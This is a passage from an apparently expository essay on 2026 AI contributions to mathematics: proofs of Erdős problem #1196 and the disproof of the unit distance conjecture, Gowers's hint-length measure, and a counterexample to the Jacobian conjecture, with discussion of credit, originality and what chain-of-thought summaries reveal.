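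Tao's comparison includes a claim about the proof and a claim about the system. The evidence for the first is good, because mathematicians could read the proof and recognise its methods. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a student who understood the subject well might have written the same proof. A solution by standard methods is therefore compatible with either memorising or understanding.

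### April 2026: primitive sets

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another. The primes are one example, and {2, 5, 9, 21} is another. For any such set, Erdős added up 1/(a log a) over its members a, where log is the natural logarithm. For {2, 5, 9, 21} this gives 0.72 + 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.91. He conjectured that no primitive set has a larger sum than the primes, whose sum is about 1.637. Jared Duker Lichtman, now at Stanford, proved this in 2022.

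Problem #1196, which Erdős posed in 1966 with András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi, concerns primitive sets whose members are all at least x. The three conjectured that as x grows, the largest possible sum falls to 1. It cannot fall further, because the numbers with exactly k prime factors (counting repeats) form a primitive set that starts at 2^k, and its sum approaches 1 as k grows. The best proven upper bound had been Lichtman's, about 1.399.

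On 13 April 2026 Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro without knowing its history. The prompt, reproduced in pr337h4m's Hacker News thread *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, included an instruction not to search the internet and a request for a "non-trivial, creative and novel" argument. After 80 minutes the model returned a proof that the sum is at most 1 plus a constant divided by log x. Software from Math Inc. later formalized a version of the proof in Lean.

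The proof uses a random process that generates sequences such as 12, 6, 2, 1, in which each number divides the one before. A primitive set can contain at most one number from each sequence, so the probabilities that a sequence passes through the different members of the set add up to at most 1. If the process passes through every large number n with a probability close to 1/(n log n), then the Erdős sum of a primitive set of large numbers is at most about 1. The remaining step is to find such a process.

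GPT-5.4 Pro built one from the von Mangoldt function Λ, a standard tool for studying primes. Λ(q) equals log p if q is a power of a prime p, and otherwise 0. Its values over the divisors of n always add up to log n. The divisors of 12 that count are 2, 3 and 4, and

log 2 + log 3 + log 2 = log 12.

Dividing by log n turns these values into probabilities, so a random walk can step from n to n/q with probability Λ(q)/log n. From 12, it goes to 6 with probability 28%, to 4 with 44% and to 3 with 28%.

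*Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) gives a version in which the result about large sets then follows quickly. It reverses the walk, with suitable weights, so that the walk starts at 1 and climbs by multiplication. The probability that the walk ever reaches n is 1/(n log n) up to a relative error that shrinks like 1/log n, which produces the error term in the theorem.

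Both ingredients were old. The identity for log n is in textbooks. The same year Erdős and his colleagues posed the problem, David Lubell used random chains in a short proof of Sperner's lemma, which bounds how many subsets of a finite set one can choose so that none contains another. But Alexeev and colleagues, including Lichtman and Tao, write that researchers seem to have overlooked the method since Erdős's first paper on the subject in 1935.

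### Why specialists had not tried it

Tao told Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* that the people who worked on the problem "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one". They all began with the same standard sequence of moves. With hindsight, Alexeev and colleagues can describe the older arguments as a walk with no randomness, which always divides by the largest prime factor and so goes from 12 to 4, then 2, then 1. An argument that uses only the largest prime factor gives an upper bound of about 1.781 and cannot do better, because some sets that meet the weaker condition it relies on reach that value.

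Lichtman had reached 1.399 by also studying the second-largest prime factor. In the discussion on Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, he said he had long wanted to extend this to the largest k prime factors, but that this led to a complicated optimization over k-dimensional integrals. He had asked contacts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to try AI on those integrals, with mixed results for small k. The specialists seem to have stayed with their method because it kept working and its next step was clear, though hard. AI made little progress on their formulation but solved the problem when working from the original statement.

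On Bloom's page, Tao first contrasted a continuous approach with a discrete one. After another mathematician objected that Erdős's 1935 argument was entirely discrete, he said instead that earlier proofs had tracked mainly a number's size and its largest prime factor, while the new proofs track all its prime factors. Press accounts explained the difference less well. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field*, reports commenters as saying that earlier researchers had begun by translating the problem into probability theory, while GPT kept to the original language, but the random walk is itself a probabilistic argument.

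### Luck, selection and credit

Tao also wondered whether the model had been "lucky". He had examined a similar walk that divides out one prime at a time, and the formula he and others found for it did not have the smooth size the proof needs. Participants in the discussion suggested that survivor bias might play a part, since people were running thousands of attempts on Erdős problems and reporting mainly the successes.

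Arb Research, a consultancy, then shared ten more runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on the same problem, again told not to search the internet. Eight claimed a proof. Tao, who had read them only quickly, noted that almost all used a random chain with well-chosen probabilities, which many of them called the "Lubell method". None highlighted the von Mangoldt walk. If each run had only a one-in-ten chance of success, eight or more successes out of ten would occur about once in 2.7 million trials, so the original proof was not a rare success. The model could regularly find a proof, by several routes, for a problem on which specialists had been stuck.

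How the model chose among ideas is much less clear. In the published summary of its chain of thought, it considers the random-chain idea early on, drops it to search for counterexamples, and then returns to it. The von Mangoldt function does not appear in the summary. Another user later had the model audit its own solution, but the audit did not identify when it made the choice either. The ten runs show that the selection worked, but nobody outside OpenAI can see how.

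Lichtman described the raw output as "quite poor" and said an expert had to sift through it. The exposition was bad but the idea was good, and according to Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), he wrote that the result was a "Book Proof", after Erdős's joke that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs. Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician who is critical of the hype around AI, told Castelvecchi that the result was "reasonably interesting", unlike the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems.

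Of the four claims against AI results, only the second clearly holds here. Mathematicians knew the techniques, but nobody had published the connection, so there was no published proof for a model to retrieve. The fourth claim, that the machine created no new concept, is harder to assess than it was for cap sets, because the von Mangoldt chain has proved useful well beyond #1196. Alexeev and colleagues use it or close variants to give a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem about the primes, to prove a corrected form of a conjecture by William Banks and Greg Martin, and to solve #1217, another divisibility problem from 1966.

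According to their disclosure of AI use, autonomous runs of GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proofs of #1196 and #1217. For the shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem, people supplied the downward chain and suggested two key lemmas, and the model assisted with the rest. People wrote the final proofs, named the chain and worked out the general framework. The model therefore found an example from which people developed a concept, much as with FunSearch's symmetric admissible sets, though here the model contributed far more of the argument.

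### Counting the contributions

Tao started a public page that lists AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It separates full solutions from partial ones and notes where somebody later found the result in the literature. According to Scientific American, AI tools helped get about 100 problems marked as solved between October 2025 and February 2026. Most of this help was literature search. In many other cases, models pieced together known theorems, often in dialogue with a mathematician. In at least two cases, a model constructed an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human input.

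Tao has also said that the more of the work AI did alone in these cases, the easier or more standard the solution tended to be, and that for many of the fully autonomous solutions, people later found earlier papers that proved very similar results in a similar way. Problem #1196 is an exception, since the model worked alone and its method surprised specialists.

The resolved share of Bloom's database rose from 35.5% in the first snapshot that Willems charts to 47.2% in October 2026, but this increase does not measure what AI added. The database does not record which model, if any, helped with each problem, and it counts a problem as resolved whether the proof is new or was found in an old journal.

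The public record also omits most failures. Two Google DeepMind studies better indicate the success rate because they began with a fixed list. In January, one team had Gemini evaluate 700 conjectures marked open, solved four, and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, another team announced that an AI agent had resolved nine of 353 problems for a few hundred dollars each. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) examined those nine in *FrontierMath Erdős*. The 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine successes belonged to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

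For their own benchmark, Bloom chose 68 of the hardest and most interesting problems that were still open in August. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other systems solved none. He and Adamczewski write that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure, and their solutions "straightforward modifications of well-known techniques". They make exceptions for three famous problems, #146, #183 and the unit distance conjecture (#90), and call their solution by AI "a watershed moment", a considerable change in Bloom's tone since January.

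### What a search of the literature can show

An earlier proof shows that a result is not historically new, but it does not always show that the model retrieved the proof. GPT-5 clearly retrieved a result when it cited a German paper. GPT-5.2's proof for #333 may have drawn on Erdős's 1977 paper, or the model may have worked out the answer by standard methods, in which case the result was new to the model. Comparing the two proofs would help show which happened, although two people can also find the same short proof independently.

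Failing to find an earlier proof is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on who looked. For #1196 it is strong, because Lichtman had written a doctoral thesis on primitive sets and specialists had followed the problem for decades. For an obscure question whose meaning people settled only last month, finding nothing may just mean that nobody had stated the answer in the same words.

Earlier solutions are hardest to find when they are worded differently, since a paper may contain the answer only as a special case of a more general result. Google's Gemini found that an offhand remark in a 1981 paper solves #1089, although the remark's author did not know it. Language models are well suited to such searches because they can match statements that share a meaning but few words. This ability also makes it hard to rule out that a model's own proof started from a passage that no human checker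 would recognise as its source.

Even a thorough literature search does not show how original a new proof is. Adamczewski and Bloom describe contamination as a spectrum. At one end, the model reproduces a published solution, and towards the other, it recombines known results in ways that can amount to legitimate research. A small change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem, and experts may need time to decide whether the idea is new or repackaged.

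After the primitive-set proof, a participant on Bloom's page had Gemini compare the ten extra runs with earlier work in probability. Some of the runs built their chains from a separate set of random clocks for each prime. Richard Arratia and others had already studied the kind of random whole numbers these clocks produce, in which n appears with probability proportional to 1/n^s for a fixed s. Replacing numbered steps with random waiting times goes back to a 1968 paper by Krishna Athreya and Samuel Karlin. The participant judged that the new part was linking the random numbers for every s above 1 into a single chain in which each divides the next. A search for "primitive sets" probably would not have found either body of work.

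## The unit distance conjecture

Problem #1196 mattered mainly to specialists in primitive sets. Problem #90 in Bloom's database, the unit distance conjecture, was far better known. On 20 May 2026, five weeks after the proof of #1196, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified proof and an assessment by each of its nine contributors. The combinatorialist Noga Alon thinks it fair to say that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

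### Erdős's grid

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n. Erdős did better by picking a longer distance that occurs often in the grid and shrinking the grid until that distance became 1.

Twelve points with whole-number coordinates lie at distance 5 from the origin: (±5, 0), (0, ±5), (±3, ±4) and (±4, ±3). In a grid with spacing 1/5, a point far from the edge therefore has 12 neighbours at distance 1, and a large grid of n points has about 6n unit pairs. There are 32 whole-number points at distance √1105, about 33.2, so a large grid with spacing 1/√1105 has about 16n unit pairs.

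The number 1105 works well because it is 5 × 13 × 17, and each of these primes factors further in the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole:

5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), 13 = (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), 17 = (4 + i)(4 − i).

Multiplying one factor from each pair gives a point at the right distance. For example, (2 + i)(3 + 2i)(4 + i) = 9 + 32i, and 9² + 32² = 1105. There are 2³ = 8 ways to choose the factors, and multiplying each product by 1, −1, i or −i gives 32 points.

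Each further prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of neighbours, but it also multiplies the squared distance by that prime, and the grid must be wide enough to contain the new distance. Since the primes keep getting larger, each doubling increases the squared distance by a larger factor than the last. Erdős's grid has about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs for a constant c. The extra exponent shrinks towards 0 extremely slowly as n grows.

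Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the true exponent also tends to 1. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter proved an upper bound of order n^(4/3), which nobody has improved by more than a constant factor. Jiří Matoušek showed in 2011 that for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane the count is barely more than linear, which seemed to support the conjecture. In 1982 Erdős offered $300 for a proof or disproof, and by 1995 the prize was $500.

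### How the disproof works

The disproof replaces the Gaussian integers with larger number systems, called number fields, in which one prime can factor into many conjugate pairs. A small example is the field of all numbers a + b√2 + ci + d√2i, where a, b, c and d are rational. Replacing √2 by −√2 throughout gives every number a twin. It also turns every true equation between these numbers into another true equation, since their arithmetic uses only the fact that √2 squared is 2. Each number therefore has two complex coordinates, its own value and its twin's.

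The first coordinates of the members with whole a, b, c and d crowd together. For example, the powers of √2 − 1 are 0.41, 0.17, 0.07 and so on, and get arbitrarily close to 0. But the absolute values of their twins grow, from 2.41 to 5.83 to 14.07. When both coordinates are used, the points stay apart and form a lattice, a regularly repeating grid, in two complex dimensions. Larger fields of the same type give lattices in *f* complex dimensions, where *f* can be as large as one likes.

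In the Gaussian integers 17 breaks into one conjugate pair, but here it breaks into two. Let α = (1 + √2) + √2i and let β be its twin, (1 − √2) − √2i. Writing a bar for the complex conjugate,

αᾱ × ββ̄ = (5 + 2√2)(5 − 2√2) = 25 − 8 = 17.

If we choose one factor from each pair, multiply them, and divide the product by its conjugate, we get a number, such as αβ/(ᾱβ̄), that has absolute value 1, as does its twin. There are four such numbers, compared with two from the Gaussian integers, and all four are fractions with denominator 17. A prime that breaks up completely in a field with *f* coordinates yields *f* conjugate pairs, and so 2^f numbers that have absolute value 1 in every coordinate. With *t* such primes there are 2^(tf).

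The construction then takes the lattice of all numbers in the field with a suitable fixed denominator, shifts it, and keeps only the points whose every coordinate lies within a distance R of 0. Two of these points that differ by one of the special numbers are exactly 1 apart in every coordinate. The construction then keeps only the first coordinate of each point. This coordinate is a complex number, so the result is a finite set of points in the plane, with many pairs exactly 1 apart. No two points land on the same spot, because the difference between them is a nonzero number in the field, and such a number never has 0 as a coordinate.

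Restricting the lattice to a window loses the pairs that straddle the edge. A disc of radius 10 shares about 94% of its area with a copy shifted by 1, so with *f* coordinates roughly 0.94^f of the pairs remain. Larger discs bring the 0.94 as close to 1 as the proof requires.

Suppose that after all losses each point has on average at least G^f partners, and that the window holds at most P^f points, where G and P are fixed numbers above 1. Then n is at most P^f, and

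G^f = (P^f)^δ ≥ n^δ, where δ = log G / log P.

The set therefore has at least ½ × n^(1+δ) unit pairs, since the count of partners includes each pair at most twice. In Erdős's grid, each doubling of the number of partners multiplies the points required by a larger factor than the last. Here, raising *f* by one multiplies the number of points allowed and the number of partners each by a fixed factor, so δ stays constant and the exponent does not fall towards 1.

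### Fields that keep growing

In the example with 17, the factors were actual numbers, but in most number fields a prime breaks into ideals, which stand in for factors that may not exist as numbers. Ideals fall into a finite number of classes, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class always corresponds to a number. If the field has h classes, then by the pigeonhole principle some class contains at least 2^(tf)/h of the 2^(tf) products, and the ratios within that class give the special numbers. The proof needs h to grow more slowly than 2^(tf).

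The discriminant, which measures how thinly a field's whole numbers are spread, limits the size of *h*. So the proof needs an infinite sequence of fields in which *f* grows, the discriminant grows only exponentially with *f*, and the same *t* primes split completely in every field.

Infinite class field towers supply such a sequence. Mathematicians build a tower by repeatedly enlarging a field in a way that gives no prime a repeated factor, so the discriminant grows only exponentially. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in 1964 that some towers never end. They proved that the group formed by the symmetries of the whole tower is infinite if it needs *d* generators and *r* relations, with *r* at most *d*²/4.

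Requiring a prime to split completely throughout the tower adds a few relations, and the bound d²/4 allows many. In the model's proof, presented in OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, the tower starts from a field of degree 3 built from ℓ primes. This gives at least ℓ − 1 generators, and each prime required to split adds three relations, so the proof can impose the condition on about ℓ²/100 primes. The logarithm of h, per coordinate, grows only like ℓ log ℓ. Because ℓ² grows faster than ℓ log ℓ, the 2^(tf) choices outnumber the classes when ℓ is large enough. The proof then fixes ℓ and the primes and lets *f* go to infinity.

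### The size of the gain

The model proved that δ is positive without computing it. Alon and colleagues got about 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ from a simplified version that uses only the prime 101. To make one prime suffice, they raised its factors to powers of nearly 10¹⁸, which makes the allowance of points enormous. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, reached 0.014 by tightening every step. His main improvement was to admit primes that break up only partly, which can be far smaller than those that break up completely. He used 22 of them, from 2 to 179. δ is the growth rate of the partners divided by that of the points, which in his version is 3.88 ÷ 275.06.

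Sawin's sets are too large to draw. If we keep only the leading term of the count for Erdős's grid, they have more unit distances than the grid only once n, the number of points, has about 10²¹ digits.

Sawin showed that this argument can't push the exponent past 1.243, which is short of the upper bound of 4/3, without improvements to two of its main steps. Others have since searched for better choices of primes. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026), whose author is not a specialist in algebraic number theory, treats the choice as an optimization problem. It also mentions an independent result by Tseng with an exponent of about 1.0316.

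### What the model borrowed and what it added

Most parts of the argument can be clearly traced to earlier work. Alon and colleagues write that it relies crucially on ideas attributable, at least in retrospect, to Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, to Golod and Shafarevich, and to Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. They also point to Hendrik Lenstra, Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman, who used class field towers to design error-correcting codes and pack spheres.

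| Part of the proof | Earlier work | What is different here |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the points as whole numbers of a field | Erdős's grid, seen as Gaussian integers | the degree of the field grows without limit |
| Pigeonhole argument on ideal classes | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, who credit a suggestion by Michel and Soundararajan | it yields many numbers where they needed one |
| Endless towers with controlled discriminants | Golod and Shafarevich | nothing |
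| Primes that break up completely throughout a tower | Hajir and Maire, later with Ramakrishna | nothing, and a weaker version is enough |
| Lattices from towers | Lenstra, Litsyn and Tsfasman, in high dimensions | projection to the plane |

Even the idea of looking for a counterexample in number fields was not entirely new. The model contributed the idea of letting the degree of the field grow while keeping the primes and the window size fixed, using towers built for other purposes. This is transfer in the sense of the earlier sections, and the third of the four claims, that people already knew the connection, is false for this step.

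Will Sawin explains in the companion paper why the step looked unpromising. Someone who wants to generalize Erdős's grid would naturally choose one field other than the Gaussian integers, keep it fixed, and take larger and larger discs. The best choice of primes is then all the suitable ones up to some limit, which gives the same bound as Erdős's for every field. Any differences between fields appear only in smaller terms that fluctuate unpredictably. A mathematician who had done this calculation would have concluded that the choice of field doesn't matter, and would have had no reason to try a sequence of them.

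The number theorist Arul Shankar describes the change as a swap in which the model fixed the primes and varied the field, whereas Erdős had fixed the field and let more primes contribute. Shankar notes that number theorists who study statistics of fields routinely make this swap, but rarely with a tower.

The borrowed parts also raised a question of credit. The model's answer, which OpenAI reprints word for word, names Golod, Shafarevich, Chebotarev and Minkowski, and refers to "a standard form" of the tower argument with prescribed splitting. It does not name Hajir, Maire, Ramakrishna, Ellenberg or Venkatesh. The people who edited the proof for publication credited Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, but their reference list includes nothing by Ellenberg and Venkatesh.

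Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, points out that when a person fails to cite earlier work, colleagues assume the person did not know it. A language model is in some sense "familiar" with all of it, so a missing citation is not evidence of independent discovery. Victor Wang asks whether Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna expected a company to use their papers for a headline result.

### Would people have found it?

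Shankar gives the model the most credit. He writes that current models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas, and then carrying them out to fruition", and calls the proof very "human", though extremely ingenious. Alon stresses that the model did what many excellent researchers had tried and failed to do.

Bloom's surprise faded somewhat as he learned first that the result was a counterexample and then that it was a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalization of Erdős's own construction. He explains the long delay by saying that a single mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try seriously to disprove a conjecture that Erdős kept saying was true, believe that other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to recognise that existing theorems supply the towers. Bloom credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience"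 and knowledge of a vast amount of technical machinery.

Wood thinks the nine would have found a counterexample if somebody had assembled them a month earlier to look for one and they had spent as much time on it as they spent studying the model's proof. She adds that nobody had a reason to assemble them. Schneier and Rafi made much the same argument in August.

Jacob Tsimerman's experience is the best available test of this claim. He had briefly worked on the problem, looking for a counterexample in a varying family of number fields at the suggestion of the mathematician Boris Alexeev. He therefore met three of Bloom's four conditions and lacked only the time. He thought of letting the degree of the fields grow, but kept it bounded. He calls letting it grow "a very scary dynamic" that often fails and makes it hard to keep one's intuition. He also warns that it is always tempting to call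 a proof obvious once it is finished.

Tsimerman's brief attempt alone doesn't refute a claim about a group of experts, but it does show that the right background, the right side of the question and the right kind of object were not enough. Wood's experts would also have had a reason to believe that persistence would succeed, which Tsimerman lacked. Bloom, Sawin and others later used similar techniques on another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture, which says that a finite set of numbers must have either many different sums or many different products. According to Smithsonian magazine, they solved it. Bloom had thought about that problem quite a bit beforehand, and said that people try harder "once you know that something might be possible".

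Daniel Litt, who checked the proof for OpenAI, calls it the first autonomous AI result that he finds exciting in itself. He compares it with two other well-known problems that were solved by short, clever arguments, the finite field Kakeya conjecture and the sensitivity conjecture. He suggests that such problems stay open because the people working on them share a mistaken belief or don't know the relevant field. If so, he says, mathematics has missed out on some good work because of specialization. He also contrasts people, who choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, with AI systems that work through entire lists of problems.

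OpenAI's model found this proof while the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Wood objects that the published result leaves out all the times AI has produced an incorrect proof.

The nine disagree less about the mathematics than about what deserves praise. Shankar and Bloom both describe a generalization of Erdős's grid that uses known theory. Shankar calls the generalization an original idea, while Bloom emphasizes the willingness to pursue it, but both are describing the selection of an approach.

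Bloom also asks whether the proof taught people anything new about the problem, and answers "a moderated yes". Number theory evidently has more to contribute to discrete geometry than people suspected, but the proof introduces no new geometric tools, whereas a proof that the conjecture was true would probably have introduced some. Sawin found serious obstacles to extending the method to two closely related questions, the smallest number of different distances that n points can determine and the unit distance problem in three dimensions. In the first, a prime p improves the count by a factor of only about 1 + 1/p, too little to offset the growth of the discriminant.

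### Gowers's hint length

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who runs a group in automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, tries to quantify this argument. When he first heard of the result, on a video call, he mistook it for a proof of the conjecture and spent the evening adjusting to the thought that "maybe it would be all over for mathematicians very soon". The next morning he learned that it was a disproof and felt relieved, and he asks why that was a relief.

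His group has an informal idea of what makes a problem hard, which he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Similarly, the difficulty of a proof is the length in bits of the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. An expert who already knows most of the ingredients needs only a short hint, even if the written proof is long.

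One objection is that an expert never strictly needs a hint of k bits, because he or she could try all 2^k possible hints in turn. Gowers therefore adjusts the measure to something like

2^k + t,

where t is the time the expert takes to finish the proof once given the hint. Suppose, with invented figures, that trying a hint takes an hour and that an expert would need 5,000 hours with no hint, 500 hours after a hint of 10 bits, and 10 hours after one of 20 bits. The totals are 5,001, then 1,524, then more than a million. The 10-bit hint gives the smallest total, and that total is the difficulty. The formula favours hints that save a great deal of work for their length.

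Gowers then writes some trial hints for the unit distance problem, imagining a book that assigns short codes to common advice.

The first hint is to look for a counterexample. In the book this counts as one bit, since the alternative is to look for a proof. Gowers argues that it should count for more, because he had thought a little about the problem and it had never occurred to him to try to disprove it. By the standard measure in information theory, if an expert gives the conjecture a 1 in 32 chance of being false, learning that it is false provides log₂ 32 = 5 bits.

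Another generic move then leads the expert back to Erdős's grid. Gowers thinks that an expert who saw its points as Gaussian integers would quite quickly try other number fields without further help. He asked Sawin about the next step, and Sawin suggested trying fields of increasing degree while keeping the size of the prime ideals bounded. Sawin thought that this would help substantially but would probably not reduce the rest to an exercise.

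Gowers's impression is that the hints needed are fairly short in total, even with an allowance for surprise, because the literature already contained many of the ideas and "look it up" adds little. He contrasts this with Larry Guth and Nets Katz's near-complete solution of the distinct distances problem, the question of how few different distances n points can determine. Their proof brought several surprising ideas into the subject, which others then used to solve many further problems. Gowers's hunch is that an expert would have needed quite a bit more guidance to find that proof. This would justify his relief, since AI might have an advantage on problems with short hints, thanks to its wide knowledge and its freedom to spend time on unlikely directions.

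He acknowledges several weaknesses. He says that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail, and that he is "speculating wildly". It is unclear what counts as an exercise, and the time an expert needs depends on motivation. The formula also leaves out the time spent exploring a branching tree of hints, and it gives too little weight to short hints that point to ideas with "no right to work". He believes that one can correct for these last two problems, but he does not do so.

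Another problem with the measure is that it depends on which expert receives the hints. A combinatorialist unfamiliar with class field towers would need a long explanation where Sawin needs a phrase. People who write hints after reading the proof are also likely to leave out choices that now seem obvious to them. Tsimerman had in effect received the early hints and had considered the one about increasing degree, but he still had to decide how large the primes and the window should be, whether to take large products, and how completely the primes should split. If each of these four choices had four plausible answers, together they would add 8 bits, or 256 combinations, and an expert might need days to examine each one.

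Hint length is still a better guide than whether the techniques were known, because it counts choosing the right ones as part of the achievement. Gowers said he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation".

Gowers also bet that progress would not level off soon, and that AI would soon solve many problems that people would find hard to dismiss as easier than expected. He assumed that efficiency would keep improving as usual, so that a much smaller model could do next year what a large one does this year. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis.

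### The chain of thought as evidence

OpenAI says it used a general-purpose model that it had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor aimed at this problem. The AI-written prompt required a complete proof or disproof and ruled out partial progress. It presented the two outcomes evenly, so the model was not told to prove what Erdős believed. A separate AI pipeline graded the answer as probably correct before any person studied it.

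The proof paper reprints the model's final answer, but OpenAI has not released the original chain of thought. It instead published *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, a summary of more than 100 pages. Smithsonian magazine reported that OpenAI had not released the model's original output, which is true only of the chain of thought.

The summary begins with a count of the points at a given distance in Erdős's grid and a search for loopholes in the wording of the question. The model then tries several constructions. Taking the sums of all subsets of d unit vectors gives n = 2^d points but only about ½ n log₂ n pairs at unit distance, fewer than the grid. Roots of unity, which are evenly spaced points on the unit circle, also do worse than the grid. The powers of (3 + 4i)/5 all have absolute value 1, but after clearing denominators they are Gaussian integers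 again.

The model uses these failures to narrow the problem to whether "many unit vectors [can] live in a low-rank additive group", that is, whether many vectors of length 1 can all be integer combinations of a few basic vectors.

The model then tries to prove the conjecture with known tools from geometry and graph theory, and every attempt fails. Its approach changes after a remark about how complicated the coordinates of the best arrangements might be. Any finite arrangement has an equivalent one whose coordinates are algebraic, that is, roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, but the degree of those polynomials may be enormous. The model first treats this as an obstacle. It then suggests that the enormous degree might itself be a source of counterexamples, and concludes, "Number fields deserve a closer look." Soon afterwards it writes that the extra coordinates "may kill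 the gain", a concern close to Tsimerman's.

Shankar found that the model spent most of its reasoning looking for a counterexample, and that it moved quickly through ideas from many fields until it reached the crucial one, which it then pursued methodically. He infers that the model has some combination of good intuition, willingness to try ideas that are unlikely to work, and a tendency to attempt constructions.

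The late pages of the chain of thought consist largely of repeated checks. One tests whether a set that fits inside a fixed disc could contradict the known upper bound, and concludes that it does not. Others consider towers whose degrees grow by powers of 2, where the fields might stop being real. Alon and colleagues found it unclear why the final proof uses powers of 3, which makes it slightly more awkward. The checks with powers of 2 explain this choice, and the final answer includes a passing remark that 3 avoids these complications.

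The summary is fairly good evidence that the model did not retrieve a known disproof. A model that had recalled a published construction would have had little reason to try a dozen failed ones first, and no specialist has found an earlier disproof. The summary is weaker evidence about where the crucial idea came from, because the text was rewritten and outsiders cannot tell what was removed. Gowers also raises the possibility that a lot of "actual thought" goes on behind each visible step. Wang infers from the chain of thought that the model probably used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna, which fits a model that knew the parts of the disproof and had to work out how to combine them.

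The model also dismissed a route that could have worked. Early in the summary it considers units, the whole numbers of a field whose reciprocals are also whole numbers of the field. It abandons them because, in the fields it has in mind, only finitely many units have absolute value 1 in the required way. A paper on Anthropic's website, *Integral points on norm–one tori and the Erdős unit–distance exponent*, avoids this problem by using fields that have both real and complex coordinates, again taken from an infinite class field tower. Its bound, n^(1 + c log log log n / log log n), is weaker, and the exponent still tends to 1. But the bound grows faster than the n^(1 + C/log log n) that Erdős proposed in 1946, for any constant C, so it would have fully answered the question in OpenAI's prompt.

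## Counterexamples in algebra, group theory and topology

Disproving a conjecture by counterexample, as with the unit distance conjecture, requires finding a candidate and proving that it works. Three results from the second half of 2026 differed in which step was harder. Anyone with computer algebra software can verify the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in seconds, so the hard part was finding it. For non-sofic groups and exotic four-dimensional spheres, mathematicians already had ideas about where to look but could not prove that any candidate worked.

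### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes several numbers and returns the same number of outputs, each a polynomial in the inputs. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) is a polynomial map, and so is its inverse, which sends (u, v) to (u − v², v). The Jacobian determinant, calculated from a map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks small regions around each point. If it is not zero at a point, different inputs close to that point have different outputs. In the example, the determinant is 1 everywhere.

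The Jacobian conjecture, proposed in 1939, is that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. In other words, if a polynomial map never sends two nearby inputs to the same output, it never sends any two inputs to the same output.

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced in a very short post on X that the conjecture was false. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* reports that he had found a counterexample with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's language model. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives the map, which sends (x, y, z) to three outputs:

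f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, so f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map within a day using Isabelle, a proof-checking program similar to Lean. They note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with "work leading to the map". That wording does not make clear how much the two mathematicians steered the model.

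In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, Terence Tao explained why a blind search would probably have failed. The Jacobian determinant of three polynomials of degree seven can have degree 18, so about 1,300 coefficients have to vanish, but the polynomials have at most 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Written out explicitly, the example looks like a massive coincidence.

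The geometric explanation that people found afterwards removes most of the coincidence. Take a linear expression L = as + bt and a quadratic one Q = cs² + dst + et², and multiply them to get a cubic. Most cubics have three different linear factors, any of which could have been L, so most cubics arise in three ways. These are the collisions. L and Q can also exchange a constant factor without changing the product, and Tao removes this freedom by requiring that

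a²e − abd + b²c = 1.

The left side is the resultant of L and Q, which is zero exactly when they share a root. Fixing it at 1 keeps the root of L distinct from the roots of Q, so it stays clear which root belongs to L after a small change to the cubic. The map from pairs (L, Q) to cubics is therefore invertible near every point, although it is three-to-one overall.

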